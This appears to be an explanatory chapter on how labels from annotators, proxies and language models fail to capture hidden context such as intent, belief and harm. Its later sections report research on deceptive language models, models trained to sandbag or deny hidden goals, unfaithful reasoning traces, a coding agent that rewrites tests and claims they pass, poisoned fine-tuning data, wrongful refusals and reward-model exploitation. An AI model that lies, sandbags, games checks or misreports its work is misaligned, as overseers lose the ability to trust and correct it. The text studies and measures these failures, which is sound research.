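| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The outsiders missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. They labeled 83% of the tweets correctly, but calling every tweet sincere would have been correct for 81%. They also disagreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.36 and 0.39, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

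Sarcasm detectors did worse. Models that had reached F1 scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets scored at most 0.364 on this one. The comparison is a little unfair because F1 falls when the positive label is rare, and sarcasm is rarer here than in some of the older datasets. Still, a model that flagged every tweet as sarcastic would score about 0.32, so even the best model had learned little about what authors meant.

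One of the older datasets has labels from both authors and annotators for some of its tweets. Its makers collected these tweets by tags such as #sarcasm, removed the tags and asked annotators to judge the remaining text. When Oprea and Magdy retrieved the tagged tweets for *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), 831 were still available, and the annotators had labelled 58% of those not sarcastic. A tag is an imperfect sign of intention (someone might write "#sarcasm annoys me!"), but it comes from the author. Oprea and Magdy then gave models information about each author's earlier tweets, which helped the models predict the tags but not the annotators' labels. An author's history contains some of the missing context, and annotators who never saw that history could not have used it in their labels.

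Emotion labels show a similar gap. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post from the same list.

| Who labelled the post | F1 against the author's labels |
|---|---|
| Strangers of a different age group, gender or race | 0.28 |
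| Strangers of the same age group, gender and race | 0.32 |
| Language models | 0.40 |

The strangers in the first row differed from the author on at least two of the three traits. All these scores are low partly because the list is so fine-grained that confusing joy with excitement counts as a mistake. The labels matched best where the author had used a word like "happy" or "thank you". They matched badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove, where the author had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors also marked emotional-looking posts as neutral. Li and colleagues suspected that a few authors had labelled carelessly but had no way to check, so the authors' labels may contain errors too.

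The language models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. They scored higher on F1 because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. The emotions they named were correct about as often as those the human annotators named. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made very little difference.

Li and colleagues took their list of emotions from an influential dataset of Reddit comments labeled by outside annotators. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), an audit of such measures, credits that dataset with reporting how well its annotators agreed and gives it partial credit for tests on other emotion datasets. But the audit found no test of whether the labels were distinct from a comment's topic, style or length, and no check against real-world criteria.

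### Diagnosing strangers from their posts

Researchers who want to detect mental illness from social media rarely have medical diagnoses, so they often infer them from what people do online. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three of these substitutes for a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They trained one model on each substitute and a fourth on people whom clinicians had examined, then tried all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people.

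| What counted as schizophrenia in training | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on examined people |
|---|---|---|
| Following a schizophrenia organisation on Twitter | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Announcing a diagnosis on Twitter | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| An announcement that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| A clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that scored best on its own kind of data did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means it usually ranked a healthy person as more likely to be ill than a patient. Carers, clinicians and campaigners also follow such organisations, and the model had learned to treat phrases like "mental health" as signs of schizophrenia and swearing as evidence against it, so it classified a patient who swore a lot as healthy.

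The third row is the clearest example of agreement without validity. Two psychiatrists read each announcement with the posts around it and agreed on which were genuine, with a high kappa of 0.81. The model trained on their labels still did no better than chance at ranking patients above healthy people. The psychiatrists may well have been right about most announcements, since people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter can differ from patients in general.

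These figures need some caution because the test included only 29 people, and 99% of the examined group's posts came from Facebook, whereas the first three models were trained on Twitter posts. The fourth model's 0.82 may also be too high. In the full examined group, 83% of the patients but only 58% of the healthy people had supplied Facebook data, so a model that detected only the platform would get an AUC of about 0.62.

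Self-reported labels can also overlap with the input. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* explains that someone who announces a disorder is likely to tweet about it, which makes the disorder look easier to detect than it is. Researchers in one study avoided this by taking the label from membership of a mental health forum and the text from the same users' posts elsewhere, and accuracy was substantially worse.

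### Labels that half the input gives away

Annotators sometimes write the examples as well as the labels, so their writing habits become part of the input. An *annotator artifact* of this kind can appear even when the full input determines the label. The best-known case is *natural language inference*, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction).

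For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, workers were shown a premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tests a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise the question has no answer, so this is a blind baseline. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied successor. Always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time.

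The workers had apparently settled on quick recipes. To write a contradiction, they added "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. For an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral hypothesis, they invented a reason for what was happening. They may have learned some of this from the instructions, where the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was that there are animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset.

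Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had answered them correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the SNLI questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. So the artifacts had inflated its overall score of 86.5%, but a model that relied on them alone could not have reached 72.7% on questions where they suggested the wrong label.

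Deleting the easy examples doesn't fix the dataset. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such cues across the labels instead.

### Recognising the annotator

A few prolific workers often write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied the consequences in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If annotators differ in how they write and label, the best prediction for an input x is

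P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | x, a),

where y is the label and the sum runs over annotators. A model that can tell from the style who wrote x can put nearly all the weight on that person's habits.

Geva and colleagues first added the annotator's identity to the input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that could have been chance. They then trained a model to identify who wrote a question, and it recognised the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91.

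Finally, Geva and colleagues tested models on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split for all five groups of new annotators. Some annotators might write harder questions, so they also moved a small share of a single annotator's questions into the training data. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy on the rest of that annotator's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which wouldn't happen if the questions were only harder. The effect was marginal on MultiNLI, which has far more examples, spread more evenly across annotators. Tests that hold out whole annotators (covered in a later section) are therefore most useful for small datasets dominated by a few annotators.

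### When language models write the examples and the labels

Many dataset makers now use language models for work they once gave to crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's premises, using the original instructions. They then trained the same kind of blind baseline on each set of hypotheses, but with a stronger classifier.

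| Who wrote the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The language models also had their own repeated patterns. GPT-4 put "swimming in a pool" into more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. It shared some of the workers' patterns too, since a baseline trained on human hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human ones (72%). These are old models, and newer ones with better prompts may write more varied sentences. But having one model write a whole dataset is an extreme case of having one annotator write many of the examples.

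Artifacts in human-written examples also persist. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" still predict contradictions in SNLI. The paper's remedy gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify, and changes accuracy on the standard test by just 0.2 points. A larger gain would be surprising, because the test contains the same artifacts and models can score higher by using them.

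Researchers usually check a language model's labels against those of human annotators. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tried over a thousand prompts for finding psychological constructs, such as negative core beliefs, in people's writing. The best prompt improved the match with human labels by as much as 65% over a poor one. They acknowledge that this check assumes the human labels are valid. If the annotators share a bias, the procedure will favour prompts that reproduce it.

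Using several language models as a panel helps less than it seems to, because the σ²/n term assumes independent errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.7 independent annotators, and adding more models can never do better than two independent annotators. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) warns that the language models used for its labels and its relevance filter may share blind spots. It also describes an earlier type of classifier that scored about 0.9 on its own test data but then confidently found symptoms of depression in sports banter. All of its training examples had contained symptoms, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they checked ordinary tweets.

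### When perception is the construct

For some constructs, the annotator's opinion is what people want to measure, rather than a poor substitute for something else. Whether a joke is offensive depends on how its audience takes it, even if its author meant well. Li and colleagues accept outside annotators for toxicity and hate speech for this reason. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) goes further and describes annotation in general as interpretive work, in which a case may have no single true label.

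Disagreement among annotators carries information that a majority vote discards. If three annotators out of ten find a comment offensive, the vote gives it the same label as a comment that offends nobody. Training on the distribution of labels instead makes the target 0.3, so the model learns to predict the share of annotators who would object. With only three annotators per comment, each target is crude, but a model that learns from many similar comments can average out some of the error.

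A share of 0.3 can still arise in two ways. Everyone may find the comment borderline, or it may insult a group to which exactly those three annotators belong. To tell these apart, a developer can give the model the annotator's identity or group as an extra input, so that it predicts P(y | x, a), and then average the predictions over the people who will read the comment. This works because annotator identity helps predict the label, the same property that made it a nuisance in OpenBookQA. The method requires enough labels from each annotator or group, and dataset makers must publish individual labels along with the totals.

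Research on faces supports modelling individual raters. Kramer and colleagues found that raters' personal tastes explained about as much of the variation in ratings of trustworthiness and dominance as their shared tastes did. The review *Face evaluation* recommends building models of each participant's judgments, because complex impressions depend on the viewer as well as the face.

None of this helps when a label is meant to record something other than the annotators' own opinions. A model trained on the distribution of readers' votes about the parcel message would output 0.4 for "honest", the share of readers who believe the customer, even though the share of customers who are honest is 0.7.

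The same model can therefore be valid for one use and invalid for another. Stefan Uddenberg, one of the researchers behind the face model, suggests in Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* that a wedding photographer could use it to pick pictures that give the right impression. That is reasonable because the couple care how they look to other people. A bank that used the trustworthiness score to approve loans would be basing its lending on strangers' guesses. Even the photographer would need to check whose impressions the model predicts, because its raters were mostly white and found faces with whiter complexions more familiar.

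## Judging honesty, intent and harm from text alone

Deception is a mismatch between what someone claims and what they believe, whether or not the claim is true. When a customer writes "I posted the parcel back to you on Tuesday", the claim could be true or false, and in either case the customer may or may not believe it.

| | Posted on Tuesday | Posted on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Customer believes it was Tuesday | Honest and true | Honest but mistaken |
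| Customer believes it was Wednesday | Deceptive but true | Deceptive and false |

A tracking record shows whether the customer gave the right posting date, but not whether the customer believed it. The record is still useful evidence of honesty, because people usually remember correctly when they posted something. But a shop that relied on it alone would accuse an honest customer who mixed up the days, and would clear a liar whose date happened to be right.

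Many definitions of lying also require that the speaker wants the listener to believe the claim, so an actor who says false things in a play isn't lying. The speaker's beliefs and intentions are both hidden context.

### Lie detection by people and by software

People, including professionals, often detect lies no better than chance, according to meta-analyses cited in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026). Their accuracy is about 56% after a standard interview and 71% after an interview designed to make lying mentally harder.

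Software appears to do better. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on detecting lies in written or transcribed statements, and pooled the results of 3,653 models on 97 datasets. Pooled accuracy was 74.4% on data with equal numbers of lies and truths. The choice of method made little difference. Fine-tuned transformers were about three and a half points more accurate than simple statistical models such as logistic regression, and prompted large language models were about one point less accurate.

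How much of that 74.4% reflects honesty depends on where the labels came from. Only 36 of the 289 reports in the review used statements that someone could check, such as descriptions of a video. In another 110, researchers told people to lie or to tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In 75, researchers inferred the label from sources such as a court's decision or readers' impressions. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a different dataset, and those models lost nearly five points when they did.

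### Arguments that the writer does not believe

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that artifacts explained much of this success. In some fake-review datasets, for example, the honest reviews come from real customers, while researchers commission the deceptive ones. The label therefore matches the source exactly, as it did for the criminal faces.

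The DEFABEL datasets base each label on the writer's stated belief. For the first dataset, in German, participants wrote a persuasive argument for an assigned statement, such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion", and then reported whether they believed the statement. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. This produced 1,031 arguments, 643 of them deceptive.

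But arguing for a claim can change the writer's mind, so a belief reported afterwards may not be the one the writer started with. For two later datasets, participants therefore stated their belief before writing. They saw ten statements, chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum. The two datasets contain 968 German and 804 English arguments, half of them deceptive.

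One pair of statements was that camels store fat in their humps (true) and that they store water there (false). Suppose 60% of the writers believe the humps store fat. Each writer argues for both statements, so 60% of the arguments for fat are honest and 60% of the arguments for water are deceptive. A model that knows which statement is true could label arguments for it honest and arguments for the other deceptive, and it would be right 60% of the time without detecting anything about the writers. To make this strategy less accurate, Velutharambath and colleagues started with 50 questions and kept the 30 on which a separate group of people disagreed most.

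They first tested the verbal cues that psychologists associate with lying, such as fewer uses of "I", less detail and simpler sentences. None of these correlated significantly with deception in any of the DEFABEL datasets. In four older English datasets some cues did, but weakly and inconsistently. A dictionary-based score for "authentic" language was associated with honesty in two datasets of opinions and with deception in the other two.

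They then trained classifiers and tested them on topics absent from the training data. On the DEFABEL datasets, the classifiers performed near chance. On DEC_OP, an older dataset of 2,500 texts in which people argued for or against their own views on subjects such as abortion, the same methods reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8. Velutharambath and colleagues attribute the difference to regularities in how DEC_OP was made. Its honest texts tended to be longer, for instance. The stance a text took may also have helped the classifiers, because if most of the writers shared a political outlook, texts arguing for the other side would usually be the deceptive ones.

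### Factual correctness as a proxy for honesty

Language models did no better on DEFABEL, even though the prompt included the points that authors can hold false beliefs and that intention matters more than accuracy. With a simple prompt, the models called most arguments truthful. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step made them more likely to call arguments deceptive. The best F1 scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from a 0.73 that came largely from calling everything deceptive.

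The models also had to explain their verdicts. Mistral-7B judged four arguments about camels, an honest and a deceptive one for each version of the hump. It labeled all four truthful and, for both versions, explained that the writer was stating accurate facts. Across the datasets, when it wrongly labeled an honest writer deceptive, its most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. So the model often used apparent factual correctness as a proxy for honesty, and it judged the facts unreliably.

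These results are limited because nobody in the study stood to lose anything by lying, and fear of being caught might produce cues that a paid writing task does not. Persuasive writing may also hide cues that would appear in a spontaneous lie, since debaters and liars use the same techniques. Participants argued against their own beliefs because the researchers asked them to, so the label records a mismatch between claim and belief, but not necessarily a wish to mislead anyone.

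The models are also old. The largest were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and current models are far more capable. Loconte and colleagues' review is more recent, but most of the models it pools are no newer. A current model might find something in the DEFABEL texts that these models missed, but it still could not tell a believer from a non-believer who had written the same argument.

### When the author is a language model

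Developers have a strong reason to want a lie detector for language models, because a model that misled them during a safety test could do damage after release. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody can properly evaluate such a detector yet, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They most want to detect *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

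Some misleading behaviour is only a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but the model is probably not trying to make her believe anything. A transcript of one conversation looks the same whether or not the model is trying to deceive her, so the only way to find out is to change the situation and see what the model does.

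Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. One prompt in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty, tells the model that it is a secret service agent whose facility has had an incident that nobody else knows about. The president then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that they were, but it surrounded the answer with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze. This counts as a lie under the test's rules, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. Most of the Google models they asked rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real products. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have raised the models' suspicion.

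A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which contradicts what it says in other conversations, so a simple labelling rule would call the claim a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and after the MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. The plain instruction seems to have changed what Gemini took to be true, in which case the claim was honest.

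### Asking separately about beliefs

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but insufficient. One is to ignore intentions and look for *known falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. These are easier to produce than strategic lies. But labeling them still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is unclear whether every line of a role-play counts as a falsehood. A model can also mislead with true statements, which a falsehood detector would miss unless someone then asked the model whether it had misled them.

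MASK tries to measure belief separately. Each of its 1,500 examples has a checkable fact and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. The model also answers a question about the fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts it answers two more indirect questions. If these answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. Another language model extracts the claims from the answers. In 150 cases that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdict agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

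This procedure separates honesty from accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure is mistaken rather than lying. Among 27 models from 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Using factual accuracy to measure honesty would therefore have ranked these models largely in reverse order.

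The neutral answers add some of the information that the statement alone lacks. The more recent *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) takes the same approach and reports that models firmly assert false claims while rating those claims as unlikely to be true. Detection based on these ratings scored up to 0.99 for lies that the researchers had induced and 0.89 for lies that emerged without instruction.

Knowing what a model believes is not always enough to tell whether its answer is deceptive. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a model that judges other models' answers reached an AUC of 0.926 on one deception benchmark without knowing what goal the deceptive answers were meant to serve, and 0.976 when it was told. Some answers in that benchmark are evasive but assert nothing false. They count as deceptive because they serve the hidden goal, so a judge that doesn't know the goal cannot recognise them.

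Belief questions also work only if the model answers them sincerely. That is a reasonable assumption if the pressure to lie exists only in the other prompt. But a model determined to hide something would lie in reply to the neutral question too, and developers most need to catch such models.

### Labels from reasoning traces and from actions

A second workaround is to label an answer using the reasoning that many models write out before it. If the reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is clear. If it doesn't, the model may have been honest or may have left the plan out. A dataset that labels all these unclear cases as honest may therefore include deceptive answers among them, and a detector trained on it may learn only to spot written plans.

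A trace can also look honest when it isn't the real source of the answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave a model a maths problem that it got wrong, then asked again with a hint pointing to the right answer. The model wrote a neat derivation of that answer without mentioning the hint. They say an outside reader could not distinguish the result from genuine reasoning.

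They also examined 1,303 traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the way the model reached its answer. Correctness was a proxy for faithfulness here too. Of the unfaithful traces, 69% ended in a wrong answer. On a subset of the traces, knowing whether the answer was wrong predicted the label with an AUC of 0.70, and none of the purpose-built metrics did better. A language model acting as judge reached an AUC of 0.78 on the full set, but 0.83 when the answer was right and only 0.68 when it was wrong.

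Smith and colleagues also discuss studying models that act in realistic settings, for example by writing and running code. If a coding agent rewrites the tests and then reports that every test passed, its actions are better evidence of what it knew than two contradictory sentences would be. But behavior in realistic settings also has more possible innocent explanations, and current models may rarely deceive strategically there.

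### Models trained to hold a secret

Researchers can also try to train a known belief into a model. They call the result a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. But training shapes what a model says, and the model may learn to say something false without believing the opposite. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of these models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

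Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then trained 13 models of their own. One of them also believes its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. They tested this belief by asking it to translate sentences such as "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The newer versions of their gender models used the secret belief in 78% of these tests. The researchers also discarded any lie where the model's reasoning trace didn't show the belief.

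The scores below come from tests of four lie detectors. Each score is a *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier of internal activity after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
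| Classifier of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning traces, reached 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only the cases where the trace revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues call the underlying problem circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. A test built this way can therefore contain only lies that some existing method can catch, and a good score on it is little evidence of how a detector would do on lies that no existing method can catch.

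### Reading the model's internal activity

Hollinsworth, Spies et al. (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, have since obtained much better results with an experiment that closely matches the parcel example. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, and the denial is true for one and false for the other. Once the reasoning traces are removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell which model is lying. A probe, which reads a model's internal activity, separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995. Together, the text and the internal activity came close to determining a label that the text alone could not.

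Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoided the labelling problem when training their probes. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood that is evident from the conversation or from common knowledge, such as an assistant misreporting a result that appears a few lines earlier. They then tested whether the probes also worked on lies that depend on the model's private beliefs. This is the remaining workaround that Smith and colleagues considered, which is to train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises. They objected that nobody could tell whether it had generalised without labelled examples of the harder cases.

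The probes generalised well to five of the eight trained models, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.997. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting the lie. This gave a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe, so the models' lies were evidently not well hidden.

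The probe failed, with an AUC of 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at maths in English and to deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label may be wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when someone merely asks about it. When the conversation included an example of the model's own bad maths, the AUC rose to 0.93. Yet Cooney and colleagues had found that their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Both findings could be correct if the belief guides the model during a maths problem but not during an interview. Labels are still hard to obtain because deciding whether the probe or the label is wrong requires an independent measure of belief, which the probe was supposed to provide.

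Another model secretly steers business customers' questions about hardware towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but it behaves normally for customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms. When free customers asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, whether the denial is a lie depends on whether that belief belongs to the model or to the persona, and the developer has to decide that before anyone can label the denial.

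### The nurse and the poisoner

Whether a request is harmful depends on hidden context too. A nurse and a poisoner might use the same words to ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the answer may help the nurse prevent an overdose or the poisoner cause one. The same answer can also affect two well-meaning people differently. For example, advice to skip meals is harmless for most adults but dangerous for some people with diabetes.

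Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the user changes a safety rating in *Safe for Whom?*. They wrote questions about health and money that anyone might ask and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance invented users whose vulnerability was low, medium or high, depending on factors such as debt, illness or isolation. A language model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with the profile of one of the invented users.

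| User | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High vulnerability | 5 | 3 |

Users can supply some of this context in a realistic prompt, but not all of it. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts professionals considered most relevant or those people said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were almost the same. With five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to nearly 4, which was still about a point below the rating without a profile.

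Another weakness is that nobody compared the ratings with the judgments of human experts. A language model that has just read about someone's debts and chronic illness might give any answer a lower rating, whatever its quality. Having the model rate advice an expert wrote for that person would show how much of the two-point drop comes from this bias. The direction of the effect is plausible and was the same for all three models in both subjects, but its size is uncertain.

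### Wrongful refusals

When intent is missing from the input, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may rely on alarming words instead. Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about a refusal or react to a trigger. A model that reacts to triggers will refuse a nurse whose question contains alarming words, and it may help a poisoner who chooses milder ones.

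*FalseReject* (2025) is a dataset for reducing such mistakes. Its annotators answered two questions that a single "harmful" label would merge. They first said whether anything in the prompt might make it look unsafe, based on "a quick, 1-second assessment". They then said whether it would be more useful to refuse outright, or to answer for safe contexts and add clarifications about unsafe ones. Annotators can answer both without knowing who sent the prompt, because the first is about how the prompt looks and the second is about how to respond when the sender is unknown.

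A dataset of harmful requests doesn't show how refusals affect people who mean no harm. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the AI company wants its Claude models to behave, calls for a model that is "genuinely helpful to the people it works with". If one in a thousand people who ask about painkillers means harm, refusing everyone produces 999 wrongful refusals for each justified one.

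### Texts that train other models

Whether training data is harmful can also depend on things outside it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found, with small models, that data with little effect on its own can become harmful when combined with other data. A "safe" label on a single text therefore leaves out which model will learn from it and what else that model will learn from, neither of which appears in the text.

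### Judging a request by everyone who might send it

A developer can reply that it doesn't need to know who sent a particular request. An assistant's policy for each text applies to everyone who might send that text, so the developer can judge the expected harm over all of them.

Let π be the share of people sending a request x who would use the answer to do harm. Let b be the average benefit of an answer to everyone else, and h the average extra harm that an answer makes possible when the sender is malicious. Answering everyone is then better than refusing everyone if

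(1 − π)b > πh.

If one sender in a thousand is malicious, answering is better as long as h is less than 999 times b. For the painkiller question, h is probably below that limit, because the packet already warns about overdoses and the poisoner gains little from the answer. For instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, h is so large that refusing is right even if nearly every sender is a curious student.

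None of these quantities depends on the individual sender. Once the population is fixed, the text determines π, b and h, so it also determines the expected harm of answering. That expected harm is an average over all the cases with the same input, which is also what training with squared loss aims at. The shop can reason the same way about its parcels, without finding out who lied. If 70% of the customers who send the message are honest, it should refund all the senders whenever turning away an honest customer costs more than three-sevenths as much as a false refund.

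This is a good answer to the objection that harm cannot be judged from text, provided the label means expected harm. Annotators who mark a request as "malicious" or "benign" are judging intent instead, and a company should not suspend a user because of a score trained on their labels.

Information about the population of askers also has to come from outside the text. For the painkiller question, π, the share of askers who intend harm, is lower on a hospital's internal system than on a public website, so the right policy for the same words can differ between the two. The population can change too. If an assistant answers questions that mention a nursing job, poisoners will start to mention one, and π will rise for those questions.

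An average rating can also hide harm to the people most at risk. Suppose 5% of the people who ask a question are highly vulnerable, and the answer rates 3 for them and 5 for everyone else. The average rating is 4.9, which looks safe. A developer who wants to protect the 5% has to give harm to them more weight, or have the assistant ask about the user's circumstances before it gives advice.

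## Reward models: what happens when a system is trained against an undetermined label

Developers also use people's judgments of answers as training data. They train a *reward model* to predict the judgments, then train an assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the earlier examples, a model gave poor verdicts on cases from elsewhere. In RLHF, the assistant writes the answers that the reward model scores, and training pushes it towards the highest-scoring answers, including any whose scores are too high.

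### From comparisons to a score

In the usual version, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the *Bradley–Terry model* turns two scores into a probability that people will prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Training minimises −log P for the answers people chose. This is the cross-entropy from the first section, so if a share η of people choose a, the best scores for that pair satisfy

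r(a) − r(b) = log(η / (1 − η)).

If 70% choose a, the difference is log(7/3), or about 0.85. As with the votes on offensive comments, this number doesn't show whether people are divided or unsure.

The assistant then writes answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. To stop it from drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the assistant and the model it started from. The best assistant under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

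(its probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β).

A small β lets the assistant move a long way for a small gain in reward.

### Paying for confident wording

Suppose an assistant answers factual questions and is right 70% of the time. It words half of its answers confidently and hedges the other half with "I think". The confident answers are right 80% of the time and the hedged ones 60%. The reward model can't check facts, so the most accurate score it can give an answer is the average accuracy of answers with that wording, which is 0.8 for confident answers and 0.6 for hedged ones. The mean reward is 0.70, which matches the assistant's accuracy.

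Training can now raise the reward simply by removing "I think". Once every answer is confident, the mean reward is 0.80, but the assistant has learned no new facts and is still right 70% of the time. The penalty only limits the change. With β = 0.1, the odds of confident wording rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The assistant then gives 88% of its answers in confident wording and earns a mean reward of 0.78.

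The reward model was perfectly calibrated on the original answers, and a held-out test on more of them would confirm this. But confidence tracked accuracy only because the assistant hedged its weaker answers. Once it stops hedging, confident answers are right only 70% of the time. New labels from someone who knows the facts would correct the score to 0.70, though labels from people who cannot check the facts might not correct it at all. Even with a corrected score, the hedges that marked the weaker answers would already be gone.

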